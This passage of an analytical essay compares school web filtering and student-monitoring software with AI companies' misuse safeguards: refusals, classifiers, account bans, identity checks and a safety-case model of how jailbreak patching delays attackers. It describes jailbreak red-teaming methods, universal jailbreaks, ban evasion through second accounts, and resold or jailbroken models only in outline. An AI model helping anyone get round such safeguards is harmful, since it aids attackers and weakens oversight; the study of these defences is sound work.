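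The swimming comparison, which the committee called "imperfect", has weaknesses. An adult can easily check whether a child can swim, but not whether a teenager will recognise a stranger who spends weeks building trust before asking to meet. A child who falls into a pool also wants to get out, whereas a student looking for pornography or games may understand the risks and want to continue. Teaching therefore suits accidents and strangers better than deliberate visits. The committee hoped that building character would reduce deliberate visits too, but its 2003 summary gives no figures on how well this works. The committee acknowledged that teaching was expensive and needed adults who were prepared to have difficult conversations.

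In 2006, Congress considered making schools block social networks. In 2008, it instead passed the Protecting Children in the 21st Century Act, which required schools to teach pupils how to behave on those networks as a condition of E-Rate funding.

### Ofsted's survey of 35 schools

British officials often cite *The safe use of new technologies* (2010), a report by England's schools inspectorate, Ofsted, as evidence that heavy blocking leaves children less safe. Ofsted inspectors visited 35 state schools between April and July 2009: 20 primary schools, 13 secondary schools, a special school and a unit for pupils outside mainstream schooling. They spent one day at each, watching lessons and assemblies, talking to staff and pupils, and reading policies and pupils' work.

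Inspectors rated online safety outstanding in five schools, good in 16, satisfactory in 13 and inadequate in one. Thirteen schools had "locked down" systems, in which staff had to unblock almost every site before a pupil could use it. All five outstanding schools had "managed" systems, which blocked fewer sites, so pupils had to take more responsibility. One local authority taught pupils to "think before you click" by asking who had written a page and whether the people on it were who they said they were. In three primary schools, a pupil who came across something unpleasant could cover the screen with a cartoon character and go to find an adult.

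Ofsted concluded that locked-down systems kept pupils safe at school but left them "more vulnerable overall", because they had too few chances to practise managing risk. Older students in two schools complained that they often spent a long time researching, only to find the relevant sites blocked. Ofsted recommended that schools move to managed systems.

The conclusion is plausible, but the survey can't show that locked-down systems caused the difference. It is very small, for a start. If the other 22 schools all had managed systems, and the type of system had nothing to do with the ratings, all five outstanding schools would still have managed systems about 8% of the time:

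(22 × 21 × 20 × 19 × 18) / (35 × 34 × 33 × 32 × 31) ≈ 0.08

The main problem is that schools chose their own systems, which a larger sample would not have solved. The outstanding schools also had committed leaders, well-trained staff and a planned curriculum. They may have felt able to relax their filters because their pupils already knew how to use the internet safely. If so, a weaker school that relaxed its filter without changing anything else might expose its pupils to more harmful material. Pupils' age could matter too, since Ofsted did not compare primary and secondary schools separately.

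The inspectors' ratings were not independent of the type of filtering system. Inspectors judged how well schools taught pupils to take responsibility, which was the purpose of a managed system, and the account of the method gives no indication that they rated schools without knowing which type each had. They published no test scores for pupils' knowledge and did not follow pupils outside school to count what went wrong. They therefore inferred "more vulnerable" from what pupils said and did on one day. Ofsted also excluded schools that had failed their last inspection.

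The evidence for teaching was weak too. Staff training was the poorest part of the provision. 26 schools said it had helped keep pupils safe, but few could show that it had.

Ofsted's argument also applies to close supervision. Its report compares an overprotected pupil to a child who always holds a parent's hand when crossing the road, and points out that a closely monitored pupil may not learn to manage alone. The UK Safer Internet Centre nevertheless quoted the finding in *Appropriate Filtering for Education settings* (2023), and the 2026 edition still cites the survey.

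### Filtering and monitoring in English schools

Since 2015, a duty to help prevent radicalisation has required schools in England to have "appropriate levels of filtering" against terrorist material. By early 2023, statutory guidance also called for appropriate monitoring. In March 2023, the Department for Education explained what this meant in *Filtering and monitoring standards for schools and colleges*.

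The standards distinguish filtering, which is "preventative" and blocks material, from monitoring, which is "reactive" and covers what users do on their devices without blocking anything. A teacher walking round the classroom counts as monitoring, and all staff should do some of this when pupils are using devices.

The version in force in January 2026, however, requires much more than walking round the classroom. A school needs incident reports at least weekly, and immediately for anything high-risk. It must be able to trace a concern to an individual, and it should tell everyone that monitoring is in place, for instance with a message at each login. Monitoring that users know about can deter them, which the National Academies committee thought secret monitoring could not do.

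The standards also require the filter to block VPNs, proxies and other ways round it. But it should not "restrict students from learning how to assess and manage risk themselves", which is close to Ofsted's 2010 argument. To meet both requirements, a school has to block the workarounds while leaving enough of the web open for pupils to practise managing risk.

The department has revised the standards several times. The 2024 changes, listed on its *Updates* page, clarified in-person monitoring, called for a policy on responding to incidents and added generative AI to the assessment of pupils' risks. GovDiff, which tracks changes to government pages, records two more revisions in early 2026 under *Meeting digital and technology standards in schools and colleges* (2023). On January 28 the department added detail about filtering, and on February 2 it tried to clarify when schools had to comply.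 The January text had been rather confusing, since schools were to work towards the standard by 2030 but also "should already be meeting" each part of it. Simon May's *Appropriate Filtering and Monitoring 2026*, written for the school software company Fastvue, reports a further update in June that dealt with AI.

The standards are not law themselves, but Eduverse's *England — DfE digital and technology standards for schools and colleges* explains that they take effect through the statutory guidance, which schools must have regard to, and through Ofsted's inspections. The latest guidance, the Department for Education's *KCSIE 2026* (2026), came into force in September. Schools previously had to review their filtering and monitoring "regularly", but must now do so at least once every school year, under a named senior leader. *KCSiE 2026*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, advises them to keep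 evidence of the review. A yearly review should catch a failure like the one at Turner's school, where somebody had switched off both the filter and its logs, but the failure could go unnoticed for several months first.

Some schools also buy alert services. *Appropriate Monitoring for Schools* distinguishes "active" services, which send alerts to the school's own staff, from "pro-active" ones, in which an outside company helps manage the alerts. The guidance calls alerts particularly effective at drawing attention to worrying behaviour but gives no data on how often they are right.

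### Monitoring software on American laptops

American schools widely adopted automated alerts without a national standard like England's. THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021) reported that 81% of teachers said their school used monitoring software. CDT put the figure at 89% a year later, and it was 88% in the 2024 survey. CDT's *Hand in Hand*, a report on the 2024–25 school year, called the technology "ubiquitous".

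*Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance of Adolescents' Social Media Activity* explains that the 2022 figure covers more than alerts and includes schools where staff could view students' screens live or read their searches. Reason's *Does Spying on Laptops Really Prevent High School Suicides?* (2024) summarises a New York Times investigation that found almost half of American schoolchildren were subject to monitoring for signs of self-harm.

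Companies that sell monitoring software to schools include Gaggle, GoGuardian, Securly and Bark. A school gives the company access to students' accounts or installs the software on students' laptops. The software scans emails, documents, searches and web pages for signs of suicide, violence or bullying. If it finds something, it sends the school the student's name and the text that triggered the alert. A filter alone may block a page about suicide methods, but it would not alert the school to a message in which one student tells another about a suicide plan.

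*School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* (O'Daffer, Liu and Bloss, 2025), the most systematic account of the industry, found 14 companies operating in 2024 and recorded what each said on its website.

| What the company said it did | Companies, out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Monitored devices issued by the school | 13 |
| Monitored around the clock, wherever the student was | 12 |
| Scanned students' emails, documents or other private communications | 12 |
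| Used AI to flag activity | 10 |
| Had staff who reviewed the alerts | 6 |
| Monitored at least some activity on students' own phones | 5 |
| Gave individual students a "risk" or "wellness" score | 4 |
| Might contact the police itself after hours | 2 |

The table is based on company websites, which are advertisements, so it shows what schools could buy rather than what they used. The count of companies with human reviewers may also be too low because it leaves out Gaggle. Education Week (2021) had reported that Gaggle used trained reviewers to decide which alerts to pass on.

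### Lives saved, false alarms and missed students

Vendors argue that their software finds students in danger whom adults would otherwise miss. Gaggle said in 2021 that it had saved 1,408 lives in the previous year. It based this number on reports from school districts and on flagged material that contained a "clear and definitive" plan for suicide. Some of those students may well be alive because of an alert. But Gaggle counted every such plan as a life saved, and many people who plan suicide get help in some other way or don't go through with it.

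Schools have good reasons to want help from AI monitoring tools. RAND's *Schools Let AI Spy on Kids with Hopes of Preventing Suicide* (2024) describes administrators with too little money and too few staff trying to cope with a youth suicide crisis. K-12 Dive reports that RAND considered these tools potentially useful in a study based partly on interviews with parents, advocates and school staff.

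As with AI classifiers, false alarms can easily outnumber real ones, because so few students are in immediate danger. In a hypothetical district of 10,000 students, ten are in danger in a given month. The software flags nine of them and 1% of everyone else, so the district receives nine real alerts and about 100 false ones. If a reviewer discards 90 of the false alerts and mistakenly discards one real alert, eight real and about ten false alerts remain. A good reviewer can therefore make alerts much more useful, but may dismiss an alert about a student who is in danger.

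The harm a false alarm does depends on the response. If software flags a student for researching the poet Sylvia Plath, an example from The Regulatory Review's *The Unintended Consequences of Self-Harm Monitoring Software*, a quiet conversation with a counsellor does little harm, but a visit from a police officer can do more. In *Your Kids Are Being Watched*, the lawyer Mitch Jackson (2026) writes that GoGuardian's alerts in Baltimore went to school police at night and at weekends. He also cites a finding by the Electronic Frontier Foundation that GoGuardian's false alarms outnumber its accurate ones, and that it flagged Bible verses containing the word "naked". Jackson opposes the software and gives no numbers to support the finding, but flagging Bible verses is a familiar kind of keyword error.

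Nobody seems to have good data on the errors that matter most. RAND researchers wrote in Time that no study had looked at how many at-risk students the software missed, and that nobody had documented how schools and police responded to alerts or what happened to the students afterward. O'Daffer and colleagues also found little research on whether the products prevented harm. The software may help, but schools have bought it for millions of children without knowing how much it helps. Bark alone covered more than 2,600 districts and over five million children, according to *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors*, a study that used its data.

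### Discipline and privacy

Schools mostly justify the software as protection for students, but many also use it for discipline. In the 2022 CDT survey, 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had helped to identify students for disciplinary purposes, while 54% said schools had used it to connect students with a counsellor, therapist or social worker (Education Week, 2022). Because these are percentages of teachers rather than alerts, they don't show that most alerts led to punishment. Teachers may also hear about discipline more often than about counselling, which schools keep confidential. Still, if schools monitored students only to protect them, far fewer teachers should have seen the software used for discipline.

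Monitoring affected some groups of students more than others. Education Week (2023) reported that special education teachers, and teachers at schools receiving federal money for poorer pupils, were more likely than other teachers to know of a student whom police had contacted because of the software. LGBTQ+ students reported more discipline because of monitoring than other students did. In 2022, 13% of students at monitored schools said the software had outed them or another student they knew. Several students could be describing the same case, so 13% is not the share of students who were outed, but even a few cases could be very harmful.

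Once a school has monitoring software, it can widen the monitoring just by deciding to flag a new category of student or content, as Kristin Woelfel of CDT pointed out in The Pitch's *Some Missouri schools use AI, digital tools to prevent suicides*. The National Academies committee's warning about punishment also applies here. A student who gets in trouble for writing something on a school laptop has good reason to write it somewhere else next time, where it wouldn't trigger an alert that could bring help.

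Students with their own computers can do that easily, while those who have only a school laptop can't, so poorer students probably have less privacy. In 2024, only 45% of parents knew that their child's school used monitoring software, according to *CDT Research Uncovers Widespread Use of Questionable Technologies in K-12 Schools*. Support for the software fell as it spread. In the 2021–22 school year, 63% of both parents and high school students thought its benefits outweighed its risks, but Education Week reported a decline by 2023.

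CDT campaigns for students' privacy, and its surveys record what people have noticed or heard rather than what the software did. But the samples are large and designed to be nationally representative, and the surveys provide better evidence about side effects than the vendors have published about benefits.

### Added to blocking, not swapped for it

Supervision could let schools block less. Mankato used it this way for one computer per school, and Modesto did so only for its staff. The managed systems that Ofsted preferred also blocked fewer sites, but all of these schools kept a filter.

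Elsewhere, schools mostly added supervision and kept blocking. In the 2024 survey by Laird and colleagues, 1,248 of 1,316 students (about 95%) said their school used a filter, and 88% of teachers said their school monitored students, so most schools must have done both. Many of those students also said the filter had stopped them from doing an assignment, so blocking had not become light. England's standards require both blocking and supervision.

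The two products also come from some of the same companies. Lightspeed Systems, Linewize and Netsweeper all sell web filters, and all three are on O'Daffer and colleagues' list of monitoring companies. A vendor that sells both has little reason to tell a school that one could replace the other.

### What drove the change

Circumvention explains fairly well why Modesto's school district kept logs. The filter often missed home proxies, so the district needed a record of which sites each student had visited. Circumvention is also part of the reason for monitoring in England, where the Safer Internet Centre lists tools for bypassing filters among the things a monitoring system should detect.

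Students' evasion of filters explains much less about American alerts. These mainly flag threats, bullying and signs of suicide, which students can write in an approved document without bypassing a filter, so even a perfect filter would not have removed the demand for them. Fear of self-harm and violence explains that demand better. O'Daffer and colleagues name youth suicide, gun violence and cyberbullying as the stated reasons for buying the software, and the Regulatory Review describes thousands of districts buying it during the pandemic, when staff could no longer see students in person. Purchases had been rising since 2013, so the pandemic can only have sped up the increase. Schools could run the software on the laptops they handed out.

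The law mattered much more in England than in the United States. The American monitoring duty doesn't extend to tracking identifiable users, so it can't have required schools to buy software that does. But the federal government helped pay for it. The Pitch cites a report by the American Civil Liberties Union, a critic of the industry, which found that lobbyists had secured more than $300 million in federal funding by 2023. Six of the 14 companies advised schools on applying for government grants. O'Daffer and colleagues could not tell how far schools had sought monitoring services themselves and how far vendors had persuaded them.

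Monitoring can either reduce a school's legal risk or add to it. Logs helped Modesto prove who had broken the rules, and EdTech Magazine presented good records as a way to reduce a district's legal risk. But a school that receives an alert about a student can no longer say that it didn't know. English guidance explicitly requires schools to act on any information they hold that points to potential harm, and with round-the-clock monitoring that information can arrive in the middle of the night.

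## Account monitoring, bans and identity checks at AI companies

Many schools began supervising students' internet use years after they started blocking websites, but AI companies seem to have used both supervision and blocking almost from the start. ChatGPT's model already refused many harmful requests in March 2023. OpenAI began publishing reports on misuse in February 2024, and by October 2025 it had disrupted and reported over 40 networks that broke its rules, according to its report *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025). Anthropic's transparency page (2025) records 1.1 million banned accounts in the second half of 2024, months before the company activated its stricter "ASL-3" safeguards in May 2025.

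Supervision was also easier for the companies to set up, since every request already reaches their servers. But an AI company may know only a user's email address and payment card, while a school knows whose laptop it is watching.

### From a flag to a ban

Software often picks up the first sign of misuse. A classifier can record a request as well as block it, and other programs can check conversations after they end. People also supply leads. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* mentions enforcement staff, intelligence partners and public sources, and OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a case in Cambodia that began with a tip from WhatsApp.

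One flagged conversation is weak evidence, so it helps to look at the whole account. Suppose a classifier flags 1% of an ordinary user's conversations and 30% of a scammer's, and the company reviews any account with at least three flags in 20 conversations. If the flags are independent, the company will review about 96% of scammers and only 0.1% of ordinary users. But a biologist whose work triggers the classifier in 15% of conversations has about a 60% chance of a review. Counting flags filters out random errors but not errors that recur for the same person, so someone still has to read the conversations.

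Investigators also look for links between accounts. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) describes a cluster of Korean-language accounts that sought help with malware. Their activity overlapped with what the security company Trellix had reported about phishing attacks on diplomatic missions in South Korea. A single account asking for help with code might have looked fairly ordinary.

Depending on what the reviewers find, the company can warn the user, suspend the account or ban it. It can also report the user to the authorities. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse (Anthropic, 2026). About 84% came from matching uploaded files against a list of known abuse images, which works essentially like a blocklist. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for images not on the list.

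Blocking and supervision help each other. ChatGPT refused when a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked it to help plan a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The same user had also asked it to edit status reports on other covert campaigns, and OpenAI used these requests as evidence of a large operation. Anthropic says it uses what its investigators learn to strengthen its safeguards, so supervision can also shorten patch lag by speeding up detection.

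### Millions of bans

Anthropic publishes its totals every six months.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Appeals per 1,000 bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 33 |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 51 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 36 |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 35 |

The nearly eightfold rise in bans in 2026 doesn't show how much dangerous use changed. Anthropic's *Safeguards Warnings and Appeals* lists breaking the terms of service and opening an account from an unsupported location among the reasons for a ban, and the totals don't separate these from attempts to build malware. Most bans probably get much less attention than the 832 that Anthropic used for a study of hackers' methods. It had banned those accounts for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and chose them from a larger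 group of banned hackers because it knew enough about them to assess them thoroughly.

It is hard to tell how many of the bans were mistakes. Anthropic overturned 1,700 bans in the second half of 2025, about 3% of the appeals in that period, and 42,000 in the first half of 2026, about 11%. The true number of mistakes is probably higher than 42,000, since some people don't bother to appeal and reviewers can reject a good appeal. It is probably far lower than 1.2 million, which is about 11% of all 11.4 million bans, because someone who has done nothing wrong is more likely to appeal than someone running a thousand scam accounts. The rise from 3% to 11% suggests that the newer bans were less accurate, unless Anthropic became more willing to reverse them.

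A wrongful ban harms a user much more than a wrongful refusal, because the user loses the whole service instead of one answer. *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*, a post on a site for programmers, warns that an entire company can lose access. Anthropic offers an appeal form, and people with individual plans can still export their data after a ban. These options help someone who used Claude for recipes more than a business that has built a product on it.

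### What the investigators reported

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 in seven areas, including cyberattacks, scams, surveillance and biological misuse. The users ranged from suspected state agencies to lone criminals. One group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and its methods and targets fit Russian state espionage.

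OpenAI's cases are similar. In February 2026 it reported banning romance scammers and people posing as law firms and American officials, according to Reuters' *From dating scams to fake lawyers* (2026). Google also publishes threat reports, which OpenAI welcomed in the June 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*.

These reports are good evidence that supervision finds serious misuse, but they can't show how much it misses. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic says its examples are not typical.

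Anthropic also reports that none of the misuse involved its strongest models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, apart from one case of distillation (using a model's answers to train another model). It notes that safeguards greatly limit how much these models will help a hacker. That may well be part of the reason, but the public could also use Fable 5 for only about two of the nine months, and the attackers were doing well enough with the older models.

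### Wider access for verified users

A company can sometimes block fewer requests if it knows who is making them. A request to find the weak points in a program might come from the engineer who has to fix them or from a thief, and the wording may be identical.

OpenAI runs a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives verified security workers more help than the public gets. Tarre (2026) reported in *OpenAI expands cyber access for verified defenders* that the programme grew in April 2026 from a limited group to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Those in the highest tiers could use GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with fewer restrictions on some security tasks. In May, *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) announced a limited preview of a successor to that model.

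According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, verified users still may not steal data, create or deploy malware, or test systems without permission. The arrangement resembles the click-through warnings that Modesto's school district gave its staff.

Anthropic introduced identity checks more narrowly, writing on its help page in April 2026 that it was rolling them out "for a few use cases", such as access to certain capabilities. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* preserves that version of the page.

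Verified access is probably the best available answer to the overblocking of biologists and security researchers, since loosening the classifiers for everyone would also help attackers. But it favours people whose employer or credentials the AI company recognises, so a self-taught researcher may find it harder to qualify. An identity check shows who opened an account, but not what that person intends or who is using the account today.

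### Estimating how much help an attacker gets

A developer that uses refusals, bans and patches together needs a way to judge whether the combination is good enough. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) show how a hypothetical developer might do this. A safety case is a structured argument that a system's risk is below some threshold. Theirs concerns novices with less than $30,000 who spend at least two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

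The developer has trained its model to refuse harmful requests, and classifiers check each request and answer. The developer suspends users who keep making suspicious requests, then warns and bans them, and in the worst cases reports them to the police. Identity checks make it difficult to open another account. The developer also pays people who report jailbreaks, and retrains the model and classifiers every 24 hours on any new jailbreaks it finds.

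To test these safeguards, the developer hires skilled people to get answers to a set of harmful requests and records how long they take. Banning these testers would waste their time, so the developer just tells them whenever it would have banned them and adds to their recorded time. A second team tries to get past the identity checks to work out how much time to add. Experts then adjust that figure to account for illegal methods that the testers can't use.

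The next step turns time into risk. If people make a attempts a year and each success does damage D, the expected damage per year is

a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here p(t) is the chance of success after spending time t on the attempt, and f(t) describes how much time people are willing to spend. Safeguards do not change f. They delay p, because the attacker must spend extra time getting each answer. If someone can use Q answers a day, and getting r answers past the safeguards takes E(r) extra days, then

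p with safeguards (r/Q + E(r)) = p without safeguards (r/Q)

Clymer and colleagues then subtract the damage expected if the assistant did not exist. The difference is the assistant's "uplift", or how much it adds to the risk.

How much patching delays a novice depends on how long it takes to get around each patch, as an invented example shows. The novice needs 90 answers and can use three a day, so the work would take 30 days with an unguarded assistant. With safeguards, each jailbreak stops working after a day, so the novice needs 30 of them. If each new one takes two days to find, the patches add 60 days. If rewording the old one for ten minutes makes it work again, they add only about a day. The example also assumes that ten people try each year and that those who finish have a 20% chance of success.

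| Situation | Days needed | People willing to spend that long | Expected successes per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 150 | 5% | 0.10 | – |
| Assistant without safeguards | 30 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Safeguards, two days per new jailbreak | 90 | 10% | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Safeguards, ten minutes per new jailbreak | 31 | 49% | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The developers in the last two rows both patch every 24 hours, but one has removed most of the danger and the other almost none, because they differ in patch reach.

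Patching is also one of the harder parts to test. In an ordinary test, someone who found a universal jailbreak could run through the whole set of requests before the next daily patch. A real novice could use only a few answers a day before turning to other work, and the next patch would arrive before they needed many more. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest patching during the test after every three successful answers or every 24 hours, whichever comes first.

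Testers may also find so few jailbreaks that the result depends mostly on luck. Clymer and colleagues propose editing each jailbreak found into several versions and giving these to different testers to continue from. This produces more data, but only from variants of the same attack. A patch might easily block those variants and still miss the next new kind of attack, as Piet and colleagues' weekly retraining did.

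The model counts a ban only as lost time. Fear of the police might also stop some people from trying at all, in which case the model underestimates the safeguards. It may overestimate them by assuming that the number of attempts stays the same after somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, since an easy method could well attract more people. Clymer and colleagues describe it as a toy model with highly uncertain inputs.

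They also give the developer a month to fix any serious weakness. In their simulation, a universal jailbreak took three months to push the risk over the threshold, so a month was enough. A month would not be enough to prevent harm that takes a few days, and they leave that problem open.

### Students and strangers

The hypothetical developer's identity checks are stricter than those ordinary chatbot users face. Real companies often have to monitor users they can't identify, and a mass shooting in Canada showed how much that matters.

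In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged an account, and staff reviewed and banned it. They did not contact the police because, as OpenAI later explained in a letter to a Canadian minister, they had not found "credible and imminent planning". On February 10, 2026, the account's owner killed eight people and then herself in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the police released her name, according to paNOW's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026).

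When a school takes away a student's laptop, teachers still see the student the next day and can ask what is wrong, call the parents or bring in a counsellor. When an AI company bans someone, it usually loses contact with that person and can no longer notice if things are getting worse.

OpenAI promised to get better at spotting banned users who return, and to change its thresholds so that it would refer a similar case to the police, according to eWEEK's *OpenAI Discovers Mass Shooter's Secret ChatGPT Account*. Very few people who write about violence go on to commit it, so a lower threshold will send police to more people who were writing fiction or venting. Schools' monitoring software has already caused similar problems, and an AI company, unlike a school, has only the text to go on.

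Bans also deter a student who risks expulsion, or an engineer who needs Claude for work, more than a scammer who loses one account and may not depend on any one company. In its October 2025 report, OpenAI described a banned influence operation, probably Russian, that had come back and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other companies' video models. Each company would have seen only part of the operation. To address this, OpenAI shares what it finds with other companies and the authorities, as WhatsApp did with the Cambodian scammers.

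Some attackers use AI models without an account of their own. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Its officials said attackers were combining hacking software with cheap open models or with access bought from "illegal API resellers", who sell the use of AI companies' models without permission (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) had reported in July that underground markets also sold jailbroken models. When access is resold, the AI company may know about the reseller but not the customers, so it can't easily tell which customer is the hacker.

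A reseller has the same weakness as a public proxy, though. It has to advertise to strangers, some of whom may work for the AI company, and one ban can cut off all its customers at once. The NCSC did not say how many attacks used resold access and how many used open models. The distinction matters because account monitoring doesn't affect a model that runs on the attacker's own computer.

The NCSC also said that good security would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the attackers were exploiting known weaknesses. Updating its software makes a hospital safer whether or not an AI company can identify the attacker.

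### What the companies keep

Supervision depends on records, but some business customers have agreements under which an AI company doesn't keep their prompts or the answers. These customers may be law firms or hospitals with good reasons for secrecy. Classifiers can still block requests as they arrive, but investigators can't read the conversations later. The company could count flagged requests without keeping the text, but a reviewer then couldn't tell a biologist from someone planning an attack.

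Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 avoids this problem. The rule is reasonable for the most capable models, where missing a serious case would matter most, but some customers with strict confidentiality rules may have to use a weaker model.

People tell chatbots a great deal, so reviewing their chats can help investigators but also intrudes on everyone else's privacy. In one case from OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), members of an influence operation asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed how the operation ran. An ordinary user may reveal an illness or a failing marriage in the same way.

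Governments can also ask for the records. Anthropic says an American agency can request that it preserve a user's data for 90 days, though the request alone does not oblige the company to hand anything over. Anthropic received fewer than 100 national security letters, orders and directives in 2024, before it began checking identities. National security letters can demand limited information about who a user is, and a company that has verified its users has more of that information to hand over.

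Companies can make monitoring less intrusive by deleting records quickly and having staff read only flagged conversations. Outsiders have a harder time checking how well the monitoring works. Piet and colleagues wanted to test their jailbreak detector on real traffic but could not because of privacy restrictions. Such restrictions protect users, but they also leave the public relying mostly on the companies' own figures.

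### Attacks that finish before anyone looks

A ban can only prevent future harm. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that suspected Chinese state hackers had used Claude to attack about 30 targets and had succeeded "in a small number of cases", according to Bloomberg Government's *Why Are Cyberattacks on the Rise?* (2026).

Anthropic's September 2026 report describes criminals who used a single stolen developer token to take full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. In another case, attackers stole a company's API key, the code that lets software use its AI account, and used it for roughly three weeks to attack other organisations. Checking the account owner's identity would not have helped, because the owner was a victim.

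If an attack does its damage evenly over its length, the share that a review can prevent depends on how soon the review comes.

| Time until the ban | Attack lasting 3 hours | Attack lasting 3 weeks | Attack lasting 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 67% | 99.8% | Almost 100% |
| 1 day | 0% | 95% | 99.5% |
| 1 week | 0% | 67% | 96% |

A novice's attempt to make a weapon may take months and do no damage until the end, so even a slow review could prevent all the damage. Clymer and colleagues had this case in mind. Hacking, however, is getting faster, which leaves less time for review. Johnson reported that Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference about an attack on an Argentine healthcare organisation in which an AI agent found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

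Companies have to rely mainly on classifiers that act during the conversation to stop attacks this fast, but those classifiers can also block security workers who ask for the same things. Automatic suspension is a middle course, in which a program could freeze an account within minutes and a person could decide later whether to restore it. That would stop some attacks partway through, but it would also lock out more innocent users while they wait for a decision.

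A late ban is still useful. The criminals in Anthropic's report went from one victim to the next, so banning them after several attacks may protect later victims.
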